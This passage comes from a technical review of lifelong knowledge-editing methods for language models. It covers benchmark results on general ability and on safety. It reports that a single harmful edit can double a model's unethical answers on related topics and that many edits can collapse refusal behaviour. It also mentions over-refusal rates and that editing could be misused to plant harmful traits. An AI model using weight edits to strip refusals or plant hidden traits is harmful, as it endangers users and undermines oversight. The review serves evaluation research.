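The results in the last column probably reflect general learning about the dataset, as in the UltraEditBench runs, since they can't come from combining edited facts. If that learning helps just as much on two-step questions, only 2 to 5 points could come from reasoning with the new facts. That would be a small gain, though still larger than retrieval's. With AlphaEdit, Llama gave 63% of the edited answers in the same test but got practically none of the two-step questions right.

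StableEdit would need about 14 hours to write 500,000 facts into Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but it would not slow down answers afterward. Retrieval needs almost no preparation but slows down every answer. Thede and colleagues used an approximate search that doesn't compare a question with every entry, and answering took at most twice as long with the whole benchmark in the store. For a well-built system, their measurements don't support Ma and colleagues' argument that external memory scales poorly because its delay grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts.

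Retrieval therefore looks like the better default for most products that need current facts. It leaves the original weights unchanged, handles single corrections immediately, and lets someone remove a bad entry. Editing is more attractive when the model must answer without an outside store or when even a modest delay matters. In those cases, merged fine-tuning is the most important baseline for new editing methods to beat.

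### Joining the approaches

Two newer methods combine elements of both approaches. LightEdit selects stored facts relevant to the prompt and has the model use them to answer. The selection step addresses a problem that Thede and colleagues found in plain retrieval, where irrelevant entries crowd out useful ones as the store grows. Selection only helps if the right fact is among the candidates, so two-step questions that don't name the intermediate subject should remain difficult.

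GLIME adds preference optimization and replay to editing. Preference optimization trains a model to favor one answer over another, which suits editing because an edit has to make the new answer more likely than the old one. Replay mixes earlier edits into later training to counter forgetting, but this requires storing those edits and using some computation to train on them again.

No developer appears to have documented long edit sequences in a deployed product.

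## How much general ability survives

Locality scores come from short factual questions, such as who gets the golden boot in a tie, and the answers are usually a few words long. A math solution or a computer program can take hundreds of tokens, each depending on the ones before it. An edited model can therefore have a perfect locality score even if editing made it worse at math, coding or long answers in general.

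Small errors add up in long answers. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and one wrong step ruins the solution. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time solves 82% of such problems (0.99²⁰). If editing lowers the per-step accuracy to 97%, the model solves only 54%, although a test of single facts might show a drop of just two points. Models sometimes correct their own mistakes, so the real loss may be smaller.

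Locality questions also resemble the knowledge that some editors are designed to protect. AlphaEdit, for example, protects a sample of Wikipedia facts, so one would expect it to score well on other factual questions. A good score on them is weak evidence about anything else.

### Damage after a few dozen edits

*Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu et al., 2024) reports direct tests of general ability in edited models. The models were Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, GPT-2 XL, and six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The main experiments made CounterFact edits one at a time.

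Their benchmarks were MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects; BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks; GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems; and CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday reasoning. They also list TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, but the main experiments rely on the other four. Besides ROME, MEMIT, MEND and GRACE, they tested PMET, a close relative of MEMIT, and KN, which changes the individual neurons that it links to a fact. These are some of the results for the base models, in percent:

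| Model and editor | Edits | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, unedited | 0 | 45.9 | 14.4 | 40.0 | 59.2 |
| KN | 10 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ROME | 20 | 44.2 | 14.9 | 38.2 | 56.3 |
| ROME | 50 | 27.0 | 4.2 | 28.4 | 20.3 |
| ROME | 100 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MEMIT | 50 | 45.7 | 15.1 | 39.3 | 59.1 |
| MEMIT | 100 | 44.3 | 9.9 | 37.7 | 53.7 |
| MEMIT | 500 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
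| PMET | 1,000 | 45.7 | 13.2 | 39.2 | 58.2 |
| MEND | 1,000 | 45.7 | 16.0 | 39.8 | 58.6 |
| Mistral-7B, unedited | 0 | 62.3 | 40.0 | 56.7 | 69.5 |
| ROME | 50 | 38.6 | 16.7 | 38.4 | 41.9 |
| MEMIT | 100 | 24.6 | 1.7 | 7.7 | 31.8 |
| PMET | 20 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Random guessing would score about 25% on MMLU, which has four options per question, and 20% on CommonsenseQA, which has five. After 50 ROME edits, Llama-2-7B scored close to these levels on both. A score of zero suggests that the model had stopped choosing any of the options, since guessing would score higher.

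ROME and MEMIT did little harm to general ability in the first 20 edits, but serious harm by 100 or soon after. PMET had almost no effect on Llama-2-7B after 1,000 edits but reduced Mistral-7B's scores to zero after 20, so a good result on one model does not reliably predict the result on another.

Mathematics seems to suffer earlier than other abilities when a model is edited. After 100 MEMIT edits, Llama-2-7B had lost less than two points on MMLU but almost a third of its GSM8K score. Li and colleagues conclude that editing harms all abilities to about the same extent, which is true once a model has lost all of them.

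One of their sample problems shows how this can happen. A program has 60 downloads in its first month, three times as many in the second, and 30% fewer in the third than in the second, for a total of 366. The unedited Llama-2-7B got this right. After 50 MEMIT edits, it still calculated 180 and 126 for the second and third months, but it left out the first month and answered 306. After 100 edits, it gave the third month's 126 as the total. The edited model could still calculate the monthly figures but no longer added all three, as the question required.

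### Three problems with these results

MEND's excellent general-ability scores are meaningful only alongside its edit success rate, which Li and colleagues' tables don't show. An editor that does nothing would also preserve general ability perfectly. In the WISE experiments on the same model, MEND had lost all its edits and changed every unrelated answer after 100 ZsRE edits. Its updates may have been far smaller in Li and colleagues' runs.

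In the same tables, Llama-2-7B fell to zero on every benchmark after 100 GRACE edits. GRACE doesn't change the weights, so this could only happen if nearly every benchmark prompt triggered the codebook. Other GRACE scores also look wrong. One is 88.6% on GSM8K, for a model that started at 14.4%. Of the twelve GRACE scores at 10, 20 and 50 edits, ten either equal the ROME score at the same point or differ from it by a whole number of percentage points. For example, the two methods' MMLU scores at 20 edits are 38.15% and 44.15%. Separate measurements would almost never match like this, so the GRACE results probably contain errors and shouldn't count as evidence against codebooks.

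The third problem is that Li and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that instruction-tuned models decline more slowly. After 50 ROME edits, Mistral-7B's MMLU score fell by 24 points in the base version and 12 in the instruction-tuned one. After 100 MEMIT edits, Llama-2-7B-chat lost 9% of its GSM8K score, compared with 32% for the base model. But after 100 MEMIT edits to Mistral, the instruction-tuned version scored zero on every test, while the base version still scored a little.

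The ROME and PMET results for Llama-2-7B-chat are also nearly identical to those for the base model. The unedited chat model scored 20.3% on GSM8K, but after a single ROME edit it supposedly scored 15.3%, the same as the base model after one edit. These results may well come from the base model. Instruction tuning probably delays the damage in some cases, but there is little evidence for this.

Size seemed to help with ROME, whose damage came more slowly in the larger Pythia models. With MEMIT, size made no clear difference.

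### Silence after 10,000 edits

Li and colleagues also used ROME, MEMIT and PMET to make 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama, Mistral and GPT-2 XL. The edited models returned an empty string or random characters whatever the input. The researchers call this the "muting effect".

Most of these models must have broken down much earlier, since ROME had reduced Llama-2-7B's scores to almost zero after 100 edits and MEMIT had done so by 500. But Llama-2-7B edited with PMET was nearly intact after 1,000 edits, so it broke down somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000. A model that scores well after one sequence of edits may therefore fail after a sequence ten times as long.

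### How newer editors compare

Li and colleagues concluded that most existing editors were suitable for no more than a few dozen updates. Newer editors do much better, though mostly on easier tests. The usual choice is GLUE, a collection of short classification tasks from 2018. Papers on editing typically use five of them:

- **SST:** is a sentence from a movie review positive or negative?
- **MRPC:** do two sentences mean the same thing?
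- **RTE and NLI:** does one sentence follow from another?
- **CoLA:** is a sentence grammatical?

Some papers add MMLU and describe it as part of GLUE, although it is a separate benchmark. The scores are F1 values from 0 to 1. For classification, F1 combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of true cases the model finds.

The table covers the newer editors that change the original weights. Their developers published most of the results as curves, so some entries are descriptions or approximate values.

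| Editor | Model | Edits | Benchmark | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit, original test | LLaMA3-8B | 3,000 | Five GLUE tasks and MMLU | About the same |
| AlphaEdit, rerun | LLaMA3-8B | 10,000 | MMLU | About 0.6 before, about 0.1 after |
| AlphaEdit, rerun | LLaMA3-8B | 10,000 | BoolQ | Above 0.8 before, below 0.1 after |
| AlphaEdit, rerun | LLaMA3-8B | 10,000 | HellaSwag | Fell to about the level of GPT-J and GPT-2 XL |
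| RLSEdit | Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 | 10,000 | GLUE, reasoning and code | Reported as preserved |
| RLEdit and UltraEdit | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 30,000 | Five GLUE tasks | Largely the same |
| StableEdit | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 30,000 | Five GLUE tasks | Close to the original |

AlphaEdit has the best evidence of preserving general ability up to 3,000 edits, because two groups agree on it. Fang and colleagues found that LLaMA3-8B kept its original scores on all six tasks with AlphaEdit, while its scores with the older editors they tested were approaching zero by 2,000 edits. Applying 50 edits at a time instead of 100 gave similar results. Adding AlphaEdit's projector to MEMIT, PRUNE and RECT raised their general scores by 43% on average, although those scores had fallen so far that they had a lot of room to improve.

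Suresh and Hariharan reproduced this stability and then continued to 10,000 edits. Between about 5,000 and 7,000 edits, LLaMA3-8B began a steady decline on SST, CoLA, NLI and MMLU, with the steepest fall on MMLU. They also added BoolQ, HellaSwag and a safety test, XSTest, none of which were in the original AlphaEdit tests. On BoolQ, where each yes-or-no question is about a passage, LLaMA3-8B's score dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits. Its F1 ended below 0.1, far worse than guessing, so by then the model was probably giving the same answer almost every time or no usable answer. Llama 3.2 3B collapsed on BoolQ within the first few thousand edits.

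GPT-J and GPT-2 XL appear more robust partly because they were weaker to begin with. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a passage, both scored poorly before editing and throughout it. GPT-2 XL's BoolQ score dropped in the first 2,000 edits and then returned to about its original level. A weak model's score can stay about the same even after substantial damage, so the decline in LLaMA3-8B is the better guide to what would happen to a capable model.

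In the rerun, the decline starts after the point where the original test stopped, so the two results are consistent. The decline does contradict the broader idea that the null space protects general ability indefinitely, though it was far more gradual than under ROME or MEMIT.

### Thirty thousand edits on GLUE

Ma and colleagues tested general ability over the longest run of edits, 30,000 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With StableEdit, the model's scores on all five GLUE tasks stayed close to the original. They largely did with RLEdit and UltraEdit too, but declined rapidly with the other editors tested. Two of the three successful editors were StableEdit's competitors, so there is little reason to suspect that the test favored the researchers' own method.

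The size of the updates may help explain the difference. Over 20,000 ZsRE edits to the same model, AlphaEdit's updates grew steadily larger, while those of StableEdit and UltraEdit stayed bounded. That growth would fit AlphaEdit's late decline in the rerun.

However, the AlphaEdit test used these five tasks plus MMLU, on which LLaMA3-8B lost the most in the rerun. StableEdit might well do better on MMLU than AlphaEdit did, but GLUE scores are a poor substitute for an MMLU test.

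The GLUE tests stop at 30,000 edits, which is only 1.5% of the 2 million in the longest editing run. The results at 500,000 and 2 million edits cover only factual questions. AlphaEdit's decline between 3,000 and 10,000 edits is a good reason not to extrapolate the GLUE results that far.

### Reasoning and code with RLSEdit

RLSEdit is the only editor in the table with results for both reasoning and code. Wang, Lyu and colleagues report that after 10,000 edits it preserves general ability on GLUE and on separate reasoning and code benchmarks, and does so better than competing editors. The comparison with the unedited model matters more, because an editor can outperform others that fail badly and still fall well short of the original scores.

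Over 10,000 edits, RLSEdit changed both the weights and the outputs for a set of old facts less than AlphaEdit and MEMIT did. These results support the idea that soft penalties can limit drift over a long run of edits. But RLSEdit's objective directly penalizes both kinds of change, so both would probably be small even if some untested ability had suffered. Benchmarks from an independent group would be stronger evidence.

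### What the tests leave out

A damaged model can often still answer GLUE tasks correctly because it only has to choose one label from a short list. After 100 MEMIT edits, Llama-2-7B's MMLU score hardly changed, but its GSM8K score fell by a third. Testing only multiple-choice questions would have made the edits look nearly harmless.

This may matter especially for UltraEdit and StableEdit. Scores on unrelated questions rise with these methods, possibly because the models have learned the form of answer used in the datasets, which is usually very short. Answering briefly would not hurt performance on GLUE but could hurt it in mathematics, where models usually do better when they write out their work. This is only a conjecture, but running GSM8K before and after 20,000 edits would be an easy way to test it.

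Fang and colleagues and Ma and colleagues both recorded the model's internal vectors for 1,000 factual prompts, before and after editing, and plotted them in two dimensions. With AlphaEdit and StableEdit, the two sets of points nearly coincide. This is evidence against a general shift in how the model represents facts, but the prompts are again short and factual, and reducing the vectors to two dimensions can hide many differences.

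Long answers have had much less testing. Fang and colleagues describe LEME, a benchmark on which short-answer scores didn't predict the quality of long answers after editing. The problems in the long answers included factual drift and self-contradiction. Fang and colleagues also tested AlphaEdit on LEME, but a long answer about an edited fact is quite different from a long proof or program. The incoherent text in the rerun of AlphaEdit is another reason for concern, and its cause is still unresolved.

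Another gap is how editing affects reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Fang and colleagues say that AlphaEdit's use on large reasoning models is unexplored. The HoReN experiments edited GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, but the scores for those edits and for short unrelated questions don't measure how well it still reasons. If small errors add up over many steps, these models should be the most sensitive to editing.

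All the models in the table of newer editors have 8 billion parameters or fewer. Larger models might be more robust, as the Pythia results with ROME suggest, but they have more ability to lose. Step size also limits the evidence, because the long tests of general ability for AlphaEdit and the normalized editors applied 50 or 100 edits per step. With one edit per step, AlphaEdit's locality on LLaMA-3 fell to zero, so the model's general ability is very unlikely to have survived.

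### How far the evidence goes for each family

Codebook methods have the strongest guarantee of preserving general ability, but it has had few direct tests. The guarantee applies to prompts that match no stored key, and it covers long answers as well as short ones. GRACE's test on ordinary web text supports it up to 1,392 edits. HoReN's 50,000-edit test measured locality but not general ability, so the claim that reasoning survives that many edits is inferred from the design. This inference is weaker for HoReN than for GRACE because HoReN matches more prompts to stored keys.

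Side memories depend on the router in the same way, but routing errors can be more likely in a long answer. If WISE, which routes each token separately, wrongly chose the side memory for one token in a thousand, a 500-token answer would have a 39% chance of at least one error. Many of these errors might be harmless, but a test with three-word answers would rarely detect them. MMLU accuracy drops with REPAIR, the modified version of WISE, so the risk is real. For MEMOIR at 15,000 edits, a locality of 0.98 makes large general damage unlikely, but locality doesn't measure reasoning or coding.

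Among editors that protect directions in the weights, there is evidence that AlphaEdit preserves general ability on short tasks for up to about 3,000 edits, but it clearly fails on LLaMA3-8B by 10,000. The RLSEdit paper reports success at 10,000 edits, including on reasoning and code. The CrispEdit paper reports only a small average loss, but this loss could build up over long sequences of edits. The claim that LOKI protects abilities other than factual recall is based mainly on its design.

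There is good evidence that models keep their general ability through up to 30,000 edits, made in steps of 100, when the editor uses normalized gradients, but this was tested on only five short classification tasks. In longer runs, the models still answer most of the edited questions correctly, so total collapse is very unlikely. They could still have lost some ability in mathematics, coding or long-form writing.

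Storing facts outside the model leaves its abilities intact when the system adds nothing to the prompt. But the simple retrieval system in the WikiBigEdit experiments always adds the two most similar stored questions, even if neither is relevant. Irrelevant text could distract the model during a math problem, and accuracy on stored facts doesn't measure that effect. A system that adds only facts whose similarity to the prompt exceeds a threshold would avoid much of this risk, but would miss some reworded questions.

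## What happens to safety behavior, and how rarely it is tested

The papers that introduced AlphaEdit, RLSEdit and LOKI do not include, among their main experiments, any test of whether the edited model still refuses harmful requests. Two evaluations of existing editors did test safety, but only one of them tested refusals:

| Work | Kind of work | Refusals | Toxicity or bias | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
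| AlphaEdit | New editor | No | No | No |
| RLSEdit | New editor | No | No | No |
| LOKI, main experiments | New editor | No | No | Only on the edited text |
| Li and colleagues | Evaluation | No | ToxiGen | TruthfulQA |
| Suresh and Hariharan | Evaluation | XSTest | No | No |

So none of the three papers on new editors tested safety, while both of the evaluations did. Three editors are too few to establish how common safety tests are across the field. But the effort of testing doesn't seem to explain the gap. Wang, Lyu and colleagues tested models edited with RLSEdit on nine general benchmarks, including GSM8K and two sets of programming problems (HumanEval and MBPP), at several points up to 10,000 edits. A few hundred harmful prompts would have added little work. Their ethical statement does acknowledge that people could misuse editing to plant harmful knowledge or traits in a model.

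LOKI's truthfulness entry refers to the test of correcting false biographies. Eskandar and colleagues scored only the corrected sentences, so the test doesn't measure whether the model makes fewer false statements about anything else.

### What the three benchmarks measure

TruthfulQA has 817 multiple-choice questions, many about common misconceptions, and tests whether the model prefers the true answer. ToxiGen presents statements about groups of people and tests whether the model can tell which are hateful. A model could label every statement correctly and still write hateful text on request. Neither benchmark contains requests that the model should refuse, so Li and colleagues go too far when they present scores on these benchmarks as evidence about resistance to malicious prompts.

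XSTest measures whether a model refuses unsafe prompts and answers safe ones that only sound unsafe, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Both kinds are necessary because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the unsafe prompts alone.

Heavy editing can make a model output nonsense, which these benchmarks weren't designed to score. Nonsense is neither a refusal nor compliance, but automatic scoring usually has to label it as one or the other. A program that looks for refusal phrases will count nonsense as compliance and make a broken model look dangerous, while one that looks for harmful content will count it as harmless and make the same model look perfectly safe. A useful test of an edited model therefore has to count refusals, real answers and incoherent output separately, for both harmful and harmless prompts.

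### TruthfulQA and ToxiGen after up to 1,000 edits

Li and colleagues tested the same edited models on general benchmarks and on TruthfulQA and ToxiGen, but used different scoring methods. For MMLU and GSM8K, the model had to write an answer. For TruthfulQA and ToxiGen, they compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the possible answers. A model that can only write gibberish scores zero on MMLU and GSM8K, but it can still score points on TruthfulQA and ToxiGen because one of the possible answers always gets the highest probability.

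Ten edits with KN, a method that changes individual neurons, reduced Llama-2-7B to practically zero on all four general benchmarks, but the model still scored 23.5% on TruthfulQA and 43.3% on ToxiGen. After 50 edits, its ToxiGen score was 56.7%. These two ToxiGen scores recur more than a dozen times among the most heavily damaged models. They add up to 100%, as one would expect if some damaged models called every statement hateful and others called every statement harmless.

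That makes the ToxiGen results nearly useless for judging the effects of editing. All four unedited models scored below 56.7%, the score a model would get by always giving the more common label. Unedited Llama-2-7B scored 42.8%, which suggests that it gave almost every statement the same label. The ToxiGen scores may also contain errors, because nearly all of them correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 817, the size of TruthfulQA, and not out of the 940 questions that the paper lists for ToxiGen.

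TruthfulQA is more informative for the two instruction-tuned models, which started well above the level of a broken model. These are some of their results, in percent, with MMLU scores to show when the model as a whole was failing:

| Model and editor | Edits | TruthfulQA | ToxiGen | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat, unedited | 0 | 30.2 | 51.8 | 45.2 |
| MEMIT | 50 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 46.8 |
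| MEMIT | 100 | 24.7 | 49.0 | 44.9 |
| MEND | 1,000 | 29.5 | 50.6 | 47.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, unedited | 0 | 39.2 | 49.0 | 53.5 |
| ROME | 20 | 38.7 | 47.4 | 53.1 |
| ROME | 50 | 26.4 | 45.0 | 41.2 |
| ROME | 100 | 28.3 | 52.5 | 18.8 |
| MEMIT | 50 | 38.1 | 47.7 | 53.3 |
| MEMIT | 100 | 23.5 | 58.4 | 0.0 |

Li and colleagues conclude that even dozens of edits can compromise a model's safety. The TruthfulQA scores support this for ROME. Fifty ROME edits lowered Mistral-7B-Instruct's score by almost 13 points, but they also lowered its MMLU score by 12 points, so the loss may be part of a general decline. Fifty MEMIT edits lowered TruthfulQA scores by one or two points, which could easily be chance on a test of 817 questions. Scores barely changed with MEND, but this means little unless its edits worked, which there is reason to doubt.

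The most notable result is that 100 MEMIT edits to Llama-2-7B-chat lowered its TruthfulQA score by 5.5 points while MMLU hardly changed. Similarly, in the base model, TruthfulQA fell from 25.2% to 19.2% and MMLU from 45.9% to 44.3%. That 19.2% is below even the 23.5% of the model that KN had ruined, so the MEMIT-edited model was probably selecting false answers more often than before rather than just guessing.

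The model may have become less truthful because its hundred edits came from CounterFact, whose targets are deliberately false. Repeating the test with true edits, such as those in QAEdit or WikiBigEdit, would show whether editing makes models less truthful in general or only when the edits are false.

Between 50 and 100 ROME edits, the TruthfulQA and ToxiGen scores of all four models rose again, even as the damage from editing got worse. Li and colleagues suspect the scores rose because editing had severely disrupted the models' knowledge. The other benchmarks support this explanation, since three of the four models were by then scoring practically zero on MMLU. The higher scores don't mean that the models had become safer.

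The table leaves out PMET because some of its results look like copies of ROME's. From 1 to 100 edits, the two methods' scores on base Llama-2-7B match almost exactly on both benchmarks, even though 100 ROME edits ruined that model and 100 PMET edits left it nearly intact. The study reports no safety results for GRACE, so it offers no evidence on how codebooks affect safety.

### Refusals after up to 10,000 AlphaEdit edits

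Suresh and Hariharan tested four models on XSTest after every 1,000 AlphaEdit edits. They report a single F1 score for each test, not separate refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts:

| Edits | LLaMA3-8B | Llama 3.2 3B | GPT-J | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| 2,000 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| 3,000 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
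| 4,000 | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| 5,000 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 6,000 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| 7,000 to 10,000 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The repeated 0.33 is very likely the score of a model whose responses all fall into the same category. If half the prompts are harmful and a model refuses every prompt, its precision for the class "should refuse" is 0.5 and its recall is 1, so F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 0.67. F1 for the class "should answer" is 0, so the average is 0.33. A model that answers every prompt gets the same score, as does one whose gibberish is always classified the same way. This explanation assumes equal numbers of both kinds of prompt and an average over the two classes, neither of which the study specifies. But 0.33 recurs in five of the study's other classification tests, which makes the explanation more plausible.

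The score therefore can't distinguish a model that refuses everything from one that helps with everything. For safety, these are opposite failures.

Even a high F1 score leaves the direction of the errors unclear. Imagine a test with 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts:

| | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcautious model | 98 | 30 | 0.84 |
| Permissive model | 70 | 2 | 0.84 |

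LLaMA3-8B scored 0.84 both before editing and after 5,000 edits. Its behavior may not have changed, but it could also have gone from the first kind of model to the second, which would help with fifteen times as many harmful requests, and still have scored the same.

Only the LLaMA3-8B results are very informative about the effects of editing. The other three models started between 0.39 and 0.42, barely above the score for a constant response, so they had little ability to lose. GPT-J and GPT-2 XL date from before developers routinely trained models to refuse. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that because all four models end up with similar scores, this kind of ability may be less sensitive to editing than knowledge is. A simpler explanation is that all four had reached the lowest score a constant response can get.

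They describe LLaMA3-8B as stable until about 5,000 edits, which is generous. Its F1 score fell from 0.84 to 0.70 over the first 3,000 edits, while its MMLU score stayed at about 0.6. If F1 is close to accuracy here, the error rate nearly doubled within the range where AlphaEdit is supposed to be safe. But F1 then returned to 0.84 by 5,000 edits, when MMLU was already falling. More edits don't normally reverse earlier damage, so some of the dip may be noise from a small test.

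The collapse after 5,000 edits is much clearer. Over the next 1,000 edits, the XSTest score fell from 0.84 to 0.33 and stayed there. The score on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no reading questions, also fell from 0.61 to 0.15, so more than refusal was failing. But the model kept some abilities. At 6,000 edits, it still scored 0.72 at judging whether movie reviews were positive, 0.65 at judging grammar and 0.42 on MMLU.

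An example from Wang, Lyu and colleagues also suggests that the model could still write coherent text after 6,000 edits. They asked models edited with AlphaEdit to write a function that checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The code was right after 2,000 edits. After 4,000 and 6,000 edits, it had one small mistake, "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". After 8,000 edits, the function compared each number with itself, so it nearly always returned the wrong answer when no two numbers were close. After 10,000, the output was almost empty. This was a separate run and only one programming problem, but it makes gibberish a less likely explanation for the XSTest score at 6,000 edits than for the one at 10,000.

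The rerun's text samples suggest otherwise. Suresh and Hariharan found incoherent output after only 2,000 edits, though they couldn't rule out a fault in the code. Reading a few dozen of the model's XSTest responses from before and after the drop would probably settle the question. So far, there is good evidence that LLaMA3-8B stopped distinguishing harmful from harmless requests between 5,000 and 6,000 edits, but none about whether it started to help with the harmful ones.

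### A different setting: one edit with harmful content

Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024) provide the clearest evidence that an edit can weaken refusals. In *Sowing the Wind, Reaping the Whirlwind*, they made a single edit with harmful content, then asked the model other harmful questions. GPT-4 judged whether each response was ethical. Lifelong editing normally involves thousands of ordinary facts, so these results don't measure its effects directly.

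The main dataset covers six sensitive topics, including hate speech, propaganda and weapons. The table gives averages over the topics, in percent:

| Model and editor | Questions tested | Unethical before | Unethical after | Changed from ethical to unethical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat, ROME | Same topic as the edit | 28.5 | 58.7 | 33.0 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, ROME | Other topics | 31.4 | 33.8 | 14.1 |
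| Llama-2-7B-chat, MEMIT | Same topic | 28.0 | 35.0 | 21.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, ROME | Same topic | 30.0 | 32.8 | 13.5 |
| Gemma-7B, ROME | Same topic | 16.2 | 24.2 | 18.9 |

Hazra and colleagues emphasize the last column, which counts only responses that went from ethical to unethical. On questions about other topics, 14.1% of Llama's responses changed this way, but the overall share of unethical responses rose by only 2.4 points because changes in the opposite direction offset most of them. Some of the changes in both directions may be ordinary variation between runs. Mistral's changes also mostly offset each other, with a net increase of under 3 points even on the edited topic.

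In the first row, one ROME edit doubled the share of unethical responses on the same topic. On a second dataset, with ten broader subjects such as history and business, the average increase was only about 3 points on the edited subject and close to zero on the others. The damage from a harmful edit therefore seems to be strongest near its topic and to vary by model and subject. Hazra and colleagues also found that when a model gave unethical responses both before and after the edit, the later ones tended to be more extreme.

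Ordinary edits may do much less harm. An edit with a harmful answer trains the model to comply with a harmful question, while an edit that places the Space Needle in Paris does not. In this experiment, the small effect on other topics is the closest match to the spillover that a factual edit might cause, and it came from one edit. Whether such effects add up over thousands of edits remains untested.

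The experiment does show that general benchmarks can't replace safety tests. Among the models edited on the six sensitive topics, the one with the most unethical responses scored 46.6% on MMLU, compared with 46.9% for the unedited model, so anyone who checked only MMLU would have thought the edit was harmless.

### What an editor's design suggests about safety

Few studies test safety behavior directly, so we can often predict an editor's effect on it only from how the editor works. The predictions below are inferences, and most of the evidence for them comes from harmless prompts.

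When a codebook or router doesn't activate, it should leave refusals unchanged. Locality scores partly support this. In the LOKI experiments, after 1,000 ZsRE edits made one at a time, GRACE had a locality of 1.00 and WISE 0.99 on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B, while AlphaEdit scored 0.65 and 0.75, respectively. But these scores measure answers to ordinary questions, not refusals. WISE's locality also fell to about 10% when the edits resembled the unrelated questions, so a router that works on one set of prompts can fail on another.

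The risk is greatest for harmful requests that share a subject with an edit. Suppose an edit corrects the name of a chemical's manufacturer and someone then asks how to misuse that chemical. The HoReN codebook often activates on such closely related questions. If it did so here, the stored value would push the model to name the manufacturer, which would be strange but not dangerous. The effect of a wrong activation in WISE is harder to predict because its side memory mixes the effects of many edits. Harmful prompts about edited subjects would be a much harder test for both designs than randomly chosen ones.

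AlphaEdit's sample of Wikipedia facts needn't cover the keys for harmful requests. If h is the key for a token in a harmful request, an update changes the layer's output for that token by:

ΔPh

An AlphaEdit update does not change the edited layer's output for a key h if Ph = 0, which means that the Wikipedia keys already cover every direction in h. Otherwise, the update can change how the model responds. Researchers could assess this risk before editing by running harmful prompts through the original model and computing ‖Ph‖² / ‖h‖², the share of each key that AlphaEdit leaves unprotected. If the share were much higher for harmful requests than for factual questions, refusals would be at greater risk than facts.

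The XSTest results fit this prediction but don't confirm it. If refusals were especially vulnerable to editing, they should fail before other abilities do. LLaMA3-8B's XSTest score did dip early while its MMLU score held steady, but its later recovery on XSTest doesn't fit that pattern. At 6,000 edits, its XSTest and BoolQ scores collapsed together, which general damage could explain just as well.

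RLSEdit penalizes distance from the original weights in every direction, so it should give refusals some protection even though the old facts in its objective don't represent them. But on Qwen2.5-7B, RLSEdit worked best with that penalty set to zero, which leaves only old facts and earlier edits protected. Editing could therefore weaken refusals while scoring well, and the benchmarks would not show it.

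LOKI takes its protected directions from the weights, which contain the results of safety training as well as factual knowledge. Refusals should therefore be about as well protected as facts. That protection may be limited, since LOKI's locality after 1,000 edits was 0.88 on Llama and 0.82 on Mistral.

Lifelong normalization, the step that RLEdit, UltraEdit and StableEdit share, limits the size of each update, but even a small update can greatly affect refusals if it lies along a direction they depend on. Ma and colleagues found that the model's internal vectors stayed close to the originals, but they used only factual prompts, and the vectors for harmful requests could have moved more. Repeating the comparison with harmful prompts would need no new edits.

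Methods that write large numbers of facts into the weights may also weaken refusal, because every edit in the usual datasets trains the model to give a direct answer and none trains it to refuse. Models edited with UltraEdit and StableEdit seem to pick up the datasets' form of answer, and they might also answer more requests that they should refuse. This is a conjecture, but running XSTest after 20,000 edits would be an easy way to check it.

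### Editing to make a model safer

Changing a model's weights can also improve its safety. Activation steering pushes a model's internal vectors in a chosen direction while the model is running. *Steer2Edit* (2026) turns that push into a permanent edit to selected components of the model, targeting a behavior rather than a fact.

On Llama-2-7B-chat, the edit raised the average safety score from 49.9% to 88.1%. The researchers also measured over-refusal on about 1,000 harmless prompts that cautious models often refuse by mistake. The share of these that the model refused rose from 60.1% to 66.4%. Ordinary steering had a much worse trade-off:

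| Method | Average safety | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 49.9 | 60.1 |
| Steering, medium strength | 60.5 | 65.8 |
| Steering, highest strength | 80.1 | 76.0 |
| Steer2Edit | 88.1 | 66.4 |

The edited model scored almost 28 points higher on safety than the steered one at about the same rate of over-refusal, so the difference is hard to explain as the edited model simply refusing more of everything. Combining safety and over-refusal into a single F1 score would have hidden this.

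This is good evidence that editing doesn't have to weaken safety, but it doesn't show that factual edits are safe. *Steer2Edit* makes a targeted change to improve refusals, while a sequence of factual edits changes the weights thousands of times without targeting refusals. If anything, the result gives some reason for concern, because it shows that a limited change to the weights can have a large effect on refusals. An accidental change might too, in either direction. An obvious next experiment is to apply a safety edit, then thousands of factual edits, and test whether the improvement lasts.

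### Repairing an edited model

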